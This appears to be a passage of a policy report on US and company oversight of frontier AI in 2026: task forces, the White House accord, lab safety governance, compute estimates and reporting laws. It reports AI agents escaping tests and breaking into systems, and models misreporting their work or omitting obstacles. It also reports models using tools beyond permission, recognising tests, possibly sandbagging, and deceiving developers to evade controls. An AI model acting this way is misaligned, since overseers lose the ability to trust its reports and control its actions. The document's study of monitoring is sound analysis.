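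Members also agreed to commission the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study AI risks. The study would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study. The council members Trump named in March 2026 included Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who both later signed the accord.

The council's members know the industry well, but an AI company's chief executive has an obvious interest in how the government describes the risks of AI. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser is most informative when he reports something against his own interest. A warning from this council would therefore deserve a good deal of attention, more than reassurance would.

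The planned reporting system could be valuable because companies have been slow to disclose incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* noted in November that developers had often disclosed agents' escapes from tests only weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting, and the members discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that provides part of the legal protection for businesses that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

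### The Force's powers and its leaders' powers

On its own, the Force can ask questions, convene agencies and companies, and report to the President. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the announcement did not specify any authority or oversight duties. The White House has not announced that the Force may inspect a company's records or models, and no company needs a report from it before training or releasing a model. In the terms used for earlier offices, the Force has coordinating authority and a reporting right, but no known access right.

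Its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs, though these vary a lot in how useful they are for monitoring AI.

| Leader | Work on the Force | Powers of his own agency |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | Chairs it; helps lead work on the accord | Coordinates intelligence agencies; does not regulate AI companies |
| Ferguson | Law enforcement and responsibility | FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
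| Michael | Reporting and response | Runs Pentagon research and has influence over military use of AI |
| Kupor | Critical infrastructure | Sets personnel policy for the federal civil service |

Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat", but he told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the most relevant powers of the four. If a company publicly promised an outside audit and did not carry one out, the FTC might argue that the company had deceived its customers. The commission would have to decide to bring the case, and a court could reject it. Kupor is in the weakest position, because his agency has no authority over power companies or banks. The agency that normally helps those companies defend their networks is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

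The Commerce Department used a much stronger power in June. It reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho). *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Lutnick, who runs the department, acted because he saw an unacceptable risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. He is not one of the Force's four leaders, so the Force would have to persuade him, or persuade Trump to tell him, to restrict another model in this way.

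The same agencies' powers could also discourage companies from being candid with the Force. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, with mixed results. By October the government was asking Anthropic to report the company's failures promptly to a body that included Hegseth and had a committee on law enforcement. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may withhold information that would help a superior overrule him. An AI company has a similar reason for caution if officials who can act against it will read its reports, even though it is not the Force's subordinate.

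Companies may still report incidents, because being caught hiding one could be much worse for them. Clear protection for prompt reports would strengthen that incentive. However, the November discussion of legal protection was about infrastructure companies, not the AI developers whose systems might have attacked them.

### The White House Accord

Clayton's group is trying to turn the promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, into working arrangements. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the signatories. Later White House statements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also acknowledges that governments might later write its measures into law.

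Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment.
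4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This arrangement resembles the way public companies check their accounts, and it sensibly lets bad news reach directors without passing through the managers who run the training. But the information goes to the company's own line command. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. As far as the published descriptions show, the accord also does not give the Force a right to the auditors' reports.

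The companies initially promised these controls without setting deadlines. On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories at the White House and agreed on some deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from an official statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

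A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards for its controls. An auditor hired that early could help write better standards, but might then have to judge a system they had helped design. The statement also mentions controls on how models behave in "critical areas", which the companies and officials had not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Semafor.

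The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Frontier AI companies have more reason than those plants to want an honest audit, since a dangerous model could harm the companies as well as the public. They also have more to lose from an unfavourable report, because delaying a release can be very expensive. The Force has not announced random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool or repeat tests.

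The dates still make the accord easier to monitor. Anybody can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. The answer would reveal less about the quality of the work. The last deadline falls only 12 days before the Force's report is due, if its 120 days began with the charter. By then its members might be able to describe what the companies had set up, but they could hardly know whether it worked.

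### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum dated 13 October, two days before the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommends priorities and tries to prevent conflicts between parts of the department. It also represents the department in dealings with theFul Super Intelligence Force. Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department.

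Under the memorandum, the department's components and the US attorneys, who prosecute federal cases in each district, should notify the task force at its request when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and before they seek charges or settle a case. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval.

Notifying Washington can keep two prosecutors from unknowingly investigating the same company, and can prevent a case from exposing an intelligence operation. But the right to receive notice can become an informal power to delay, because a prosecutor who has notified Washington may wait for an answer even if the rules do not require one. The National Law Review predicts that the arrangement will slow investigations and notes that it gives defence lawyers another place to argue their case.

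The arrangement also overlaps with the Force's own work. Ferguson's committee is supposed to coordinate law enforcement with the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies, while the Justice Department's task force coordinates enforcement inside the department and handles the department's relations with the Force. If Ferguson wanted a quick case against a company and the task force preferred to wait, neither could order the other to change course. Trump could settle the matter, but he has said repeatedly that he does not want to hold the industry back. So far this is more a structural risk than a documented conflict.

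### The case for the Force and the case against it

By autumn 2026, federal responsibility for AI was scattered across several agencies. The Commerce Department's centre tested models under its own agreements, the NSA had a central role under the June order, the Treasury ran the clearinghouse for software flaws, and the FTC and the Justice Department could bring cases. A company whose model had broken into a government website might not know which agency to call, and an agency that noticed something odd might not know that another had seen it too. Before Davis-Besse, the NRC similarly failed to bring together warnings it already had.

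The best argument for the task force does not depend on its having command authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says the case for it is clear because the United States should lead in identifying new threats. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also need government involvement. The task force also has a direct channel to the President, and its leaders can use some of their own agencies' powers immediately. LeMay's research office had neither advantage when Air Materiel Command resisted it.

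The Force has a strong channel, but it is unclear what information will pass through it. The White House has published few details about the Force and has not disclosed its budget or staff. Its four leaders already have demanding jobs, so the quality of its work will depend heavily on people the public does not know about. Coordinating incident reports requires engineers who can read a log and recognise when a company has left something out.

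Democrats in Congress have criticised the Force mainly for its weak legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. The White House account of the first meeting partly supports Trahan's criticism, because it describes a group established for 120 days. Trump could extend it, replace it or let it lapse in February. Companies would then have to decide whether to keep sending reports to an office that might soon have no staff.

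Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the Pentagon to set up a smaller, more permanent committee to study advanced AI, including how adversaries might use it and what controls would let people override it. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense must submit a report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no authority over AI companies either, and it focuses on the military's own use of AI and threats from abroad. But Hegseth cannot abolish it by memo, as he did the Office of Net Assessment, and its report is due whether or not the Super Intelligence Force still exists.

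## Safety staff employed by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A developer's own safety staff can read a model's code, question the people who wrote it and test the model during training, whereas government testers usually receive it when it is nearly finished. The company's staff have better access than most monitoring staffs that governments have created. But they work for the same executives as the teams they monitor, and those executives usually decide what to do about their findings.

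### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide risk management among three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the idea to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the research and product teams, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is the risk, compliance and safety specialists, who advise those teams, set standards and challenge decisions they consider unsafe. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board of directors. Only the research and product teams belong to line command in the military sense.

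Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began introducing monitoring of every use of its Astra model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. This work could be divided according to Schuett's scheme. The engineers who ran the agents would make sure the monitoring was on, and the safety staff would decide what behaviour should raise an alarm. An internal auditor would take a sample of agents and count how many had run without monitoring. The auditor could do this even if people disagreed about how dangerous Astra was.

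In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed an audit office that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The auditors could not stop a release themselves, but they could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Informing directors is probably the most important of these, since they otherwise hear about safety mainly from the chief executive.

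Schuett also warned that audits slow work, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. Inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the plant but did not recognise the warning signs.

A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), examined practical choices, including who should do the audits and how often. A company can more easily trust its own employees with secrets, but outside auditors have less to fear from the company's managers. An annual audit could miss several new models, while an audit before every release would delay even harmless updates. The case for internal audit still rests on its use in other high-stakes industries, because AI companies have little experience with it. The internal teams that six companies promised under the White House accord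 would do some of the same checking.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A decision has four main steps:

1. Staff test the model and report whether it has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in any area. They also report on the safeguards.
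2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders choose, reviews the reports and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The leaders may also decide without the advisory group, so that the group cannot block a release by taking too long. It lacks the power to delay that made the Pentagon testing office's report so valuable.

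A model that reaches a threshold can still go on sale if the leaders consider the safeguards sufficient. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September 2026.

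The Safety and Security Committee has more power than a monitoring staff, since it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. But the directors on the committee are not full-time employees and depend heavily on management for information.

Anthropic gives more authority to a single official. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a new model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who together decided whether to deploy it. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without a financial stake in Anthropic that can choose most of its directors. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had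 the standing to stop a release, but he was also judging work he had helped lead.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept the officer and introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every few months to explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. The safety staff can now report bad news regularly in these documents, but they can no longer cite a rule that requires the company to stop.

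Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, the developers write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" must find this case adequate before general release, and the same procedure applies to some large internal deployments. DeepMind has named bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for this kind of work. The framework does not explain what happens if a council and the chief executive disagree.

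| Office | Who receives its findings | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Recommends only |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Can delay or stop it |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Chief executive, board and Trust | Decided jointly with the chief executive under the 2024–25 rules |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Teams that want to release the model | Must accept the safety case first |
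| Internal audit, as Schuett proposed it | Board's audit committee | Recommends only |

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team did more research than monitoring, but like monitoring staffs it depended on the line command, because executives allocated the computing power.

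In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the formal authority to remove him but could not keep him out. A board committee that wanted to stop a popular release might face a similar problem, though it would be asking much less of the staff.

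Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that it never received the promised fifth. OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more closely with the rest of its research. Safety researchers may well learn more by working beside a model's developers, but after the change the team's former members had no leaders of their own to argue for a separate share of the chips.

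The staff who tested new models also came under pressure that spring. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became chairman. OpenAI kept closing separate safety groups. One was a team that advised on the company's readiness for advanced AI, and its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, Brundage said it was hard to be impartial inside an organisation while working closely with its people every day.

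In March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought a new company safety statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a standard would weaken any internal monitor, because evidence about a new model is nearly always incomplete when the company has to decide whether to release it.

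OpenAI's outside advisers on wellbeing objected to a planned erotic chatbot. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises reports by two financial newspapers, says they were "unanimous—and furious" in January 2026 when OpenAI told them it was going ahead. The company later halted the project indefinitely and said it wanted long-term research on how such conversations affect people. Employees and investors had also raised concerns, so the advisers may have been right without influencing the outcome much.

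### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

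Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at truthfully telling users what it had or had not done, and at asking permission before proceeding with tasks. Jain said it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the earlier model for similar faults. They check whether it respects warnings and restrictions and whether it deceives users about programming work or when its search tool is broken. When OpenAI released that model, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese said the company had taken particular care to teach it to stay within what the user intended (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled a successor that was worse at staying within the user's intent.

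OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but it is not publicly clear who made the decision. The Journal attributes it only to "the company". *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (Reuters, in The Business Times) and *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) do not name a decision-maker, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee.

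Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on a release, so Altman or someone acting for him probably made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But the framework's thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, while the model did badly on honesty and on staying within its instructions. OpenAI may therefore have treated the release as an ordinary product decision, outside the formal procedure.

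The safety staff's findings led OpenAI to cancel only the public release. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI would keep using the same base model to create later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe internally as well, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users.

OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model's omissions may have been less frequent or less serious, but the published accounts of the cancellation contain no scores for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model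 improved enough to meet the old standard or OpenAI applied a different one.

### Why executives decide, and what critics say

Jain's explanation of the Astra decision gives a reason to leave such choices to executives. A model that asks permission at every step is safer but may not finish the work, while a more persistent one gets more done but is more likely to exceed its instructions. Safety staff whose only job was to prevent harm might ask for too much caution, and a product team too little. An executive responsible for both safety and the product can weigh one against the other. Executives also know what competitors are doing, which matters if a delay would send customers to a less careful company.

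Executives at different companies can still reach different conclusions from similar problems. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause because it believed its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require it. Each company judged its own safeguards, and they had no common superior to decide between them.

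Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks no private company should make this kind of decision. Companies gain a great deal from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He points out that investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, so financial pressure does not always favour release.

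The Astra decision is a limited test of what internal safety staff can achieve, because the model's faults were also commercial ones. Customers do not want a programming assistant that misreports its work or uses services they have not approved. The staff would find it much harder to argue against a model that pleased its users and mainly endangered other people.

Safety staff also depend on the company for their pay, promotions and shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit agreements, to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company withdrew the terms. Even an unused threat can discourage warnings, because employees cannot know whether the company will carry it out.

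California has reduced this risk somewhat. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Safety staff can therefore reach the board without relying on the chief executive's goodwill, but a quarterly report could arrive well after a release.

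## What a monitor must see to follow AI training and deployment

An office outside an AI company may not even know which records to ask for. The table lists the main ones over a model's life.

| Stage | Main records | Who holds them | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Compute budget, chip reservations, training plan | Developer, sometimes a cloud company | New data centres, but not what they are for |
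| Training | Logs of chips, hours and faults; data lists; energy use | Developer and data-centre operator | Almost nothing |
| Checkpoints | Saved models and their test results | Developer | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Users, permissions, agents' logs, alarms | Developer | What the company chooses to publish |
| Release | Safety tests, the decision to release | Developer | Published summaries and the model itself |
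| Use | Volume, customers, purposes, incidents | Developer, cloud hosts, application companies | Surveys, press reports, researchers' samples |

### From planned run to public use

The first record of a large training run is usually a budget, because a developer has to reserve chips and electricity well before it starts. Satellite photographs and building permits can reveal a new data centre, but not whether the chips inside are used to train one large model, train ten small ones or answer customers' questions.

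European law makes use of this early planning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that the model will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to the planning stage, since developers allocate computing power in advance. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

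Once training starts, software logs which chips are running, how fast they work and when they fail. The EU's AI Office can request documents on the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy used, but it does not receive continuous updates, so it has to know when to ask.

Checkpoints make it harder to say when a model is finished. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that Anthropic put several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training, and that more of its staff adopted them over time. A monitoring office that asked only about finished models would have missed this. The office also needs to know which checkpoint each test result refers to.

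Internal deployment can last for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. The most useful record at this stage is probably the list of what each model is allowed to do. An assistant that summarises meetings needs much less attention than an agent that can change its successor's training code or the software that monitors the agent itself. The agents' logs show what they did, but there are too many to read, so a monitor also needs to know how the company searches them for problems.

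At release, companies publish a summary of their safety tests, and outsiders can start testing the model themselves. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must also submit a risk report on the model before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The record of who recommended the release and who objected normally stays inside the company.

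After a model is released, records of its use may be spread over several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces who holds them. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, runs them and provides the application, so it has most of the information about their use. When Microsoft hosts a model from the French company Mistral, Microsoft processes the requests, but the company that built the application knows more about what its users are trying to do. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody has a complete record.

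Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking for simple figures, such as the volume of use by industry and region, the purposes of requests, and how often applications let models use tools such as a web browser. Companies may object that these figures would help competitors, and users expect their conversations to be private. Collecting only totals would avoid much of the privacy problem, and Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. But totals are better for showing that hospitals have started to depend on a model than for finding a single customer who is misusing it.

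### Estimating training compute

A monitor who knows the hardware can estimate a run's training compute by multiplying four numbers: the chips, their top speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

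100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days, and the threshold of 10²⁶ in the laws of California, New York and Illinois after about 33 days. A developer that gave notice only after crossing a threshold would therefore leave little time to prepare, especially in Europe.

An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips would have to guess their utilisation and the length of the run. If utilisation is between 25 and 45 per cent and the run lasts 60 to 120 days, the training compute is between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That range is enough to show that the run exceeds every threshold, but it is too wide to compare two companies.

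The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also list a method based on the model's architecture. For ordinary language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens, this gives the same 2.7 × 10²⁶. If the two methods gave very different answers for the same model, the monitor would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

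McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the American threshold to President Joe Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models of that size. Several developments have made compute a weaker sign of what a model can do.

Reinforcement learning is one of them. The model practises tasks, and software rewards its successful attempts. The state laws close a loophole by counting the compute used for this practice towards the total. But practice at programming or hacking can change a model's abilities far out of proportion to its share of that total. In Europe, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the run above, it could use almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times the EU's own threshold, without taking on those duties.

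Developers can also spend more computing power when the model is in use, and this does not count as training compute. A model that finds a particular software flaw in one attempt out of ten has a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 30 independent attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰), and it can often check by itself which attempt worked.

Smaller models also improve as developers find better methods or train them on the answers of larger ones. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could reproduce the abilities of the model in the example two years later with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

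Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify them. Compute is still worth tracking because it is one of the few measures available before a model exists.

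### What capability tests add

Tests can show what a model does with that computing power. One of the best-known measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives models tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to their successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

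This method needs tasks that the model fails. Pistillo cites METR's finding in March 2025 that models succeeded at fewer than one in ten tasks that took people more than about four hours. By May 2026 the best models were so near the top of the tasks' range that METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It could still tell that a model had passed a certain level, but not by how much. Writing harder tasks takes time, because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

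Tests are also less reliable because models sometimes recognise them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had occasionally remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Suppose a model would break its instructions on 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and always follows its instructions in those. Testers would record a failure rate of 1 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but no closer to 5 per cent.

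Whether a model can recognise a test matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because recognising a hard programming test is not enough to pass it. A model could still fail one deliberately. Logs from internal deployment are a useful check because they record real work, although a model may also notice the monitoring there.

### How quickly findings go out of date

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a measurement of that length that is *d* days old is too low by a factor of about 2^(*d*/122). The factor is 1.1 after 15 days, 1.7 after a quarter, 2 after 120 days (the time the Super Intelligence Force has for its report) and 8 after a year.

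Four months is close to estimates that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic made in 2026. METR's series from 2019 to 2025 gave about seven months, which would reduce the factor after 120 days to 1.5.

The errors from successive delays multiply. A monitor who tests only public models starts about two months behind the companies, whose internal models can complete tasks 1.4 times as long. If the findings take another 120 days to reach a leader, models inside the companies may by then be able to complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the report suggests. Findings about past events remain accurate, but conclusions about what models can do may not. A report that an agent broke into a computer in June is still accurate in October, but its conclusion that the agent could have done nothing worse may no longer apply to the models then in use.

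### Reporting duties in law

The laws of California, New York and Illinois follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law is already in force. New York's governor signed the final amendment to her state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

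| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours, on the same basis | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

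In the three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets the specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

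Short deadlines are of little use if few events count as incidents. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database, defines the term narrowly, and the other two states use almost the same words. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

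The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted in 2026 would probably not qualify. The theft of a model might not qualify either if nobody had yet used the model to hurt anyone, although a monitor would want to know about it immediately. Under this narrow definition, companies don't have to report trivial faults, but it also excludes most of the near misses that an office could learn from before a disaster.

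The states keep the individual reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. State officials may share reports with the federal government but do not have to. All three laws allow an equivalent federal reporting system to replace the state's own. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would still require companies that used such a system to send New York copies of their federal reports. New York's office can also consider further reporting requirements, which makes its law the easiest of the three to adapt.

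Penalties in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more.

### What the laws leave out about internal deployment

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but not when its own staff start using one. For internal use, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement.

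The company therefore writes both the assessment and the summary. The laws do not list what the summary must contain, so an office may not learn when internal use began, how many copies are running, what they have permission to do or which checkpoint the company tested. If a developer begins using a model internally in early January and releases it in March, California might first learn of the two months of internal use from a quarterly summary sent at the end of March.

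Illinois will add a partial check in 2028, when large developers must begin annual independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted material, though companies can require them to read it on the premises and restrict note-taking. The state receives a redacted report.

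These auditors have much better access than the state officials who read their reports. But they check whether a company complied with the law and its own safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

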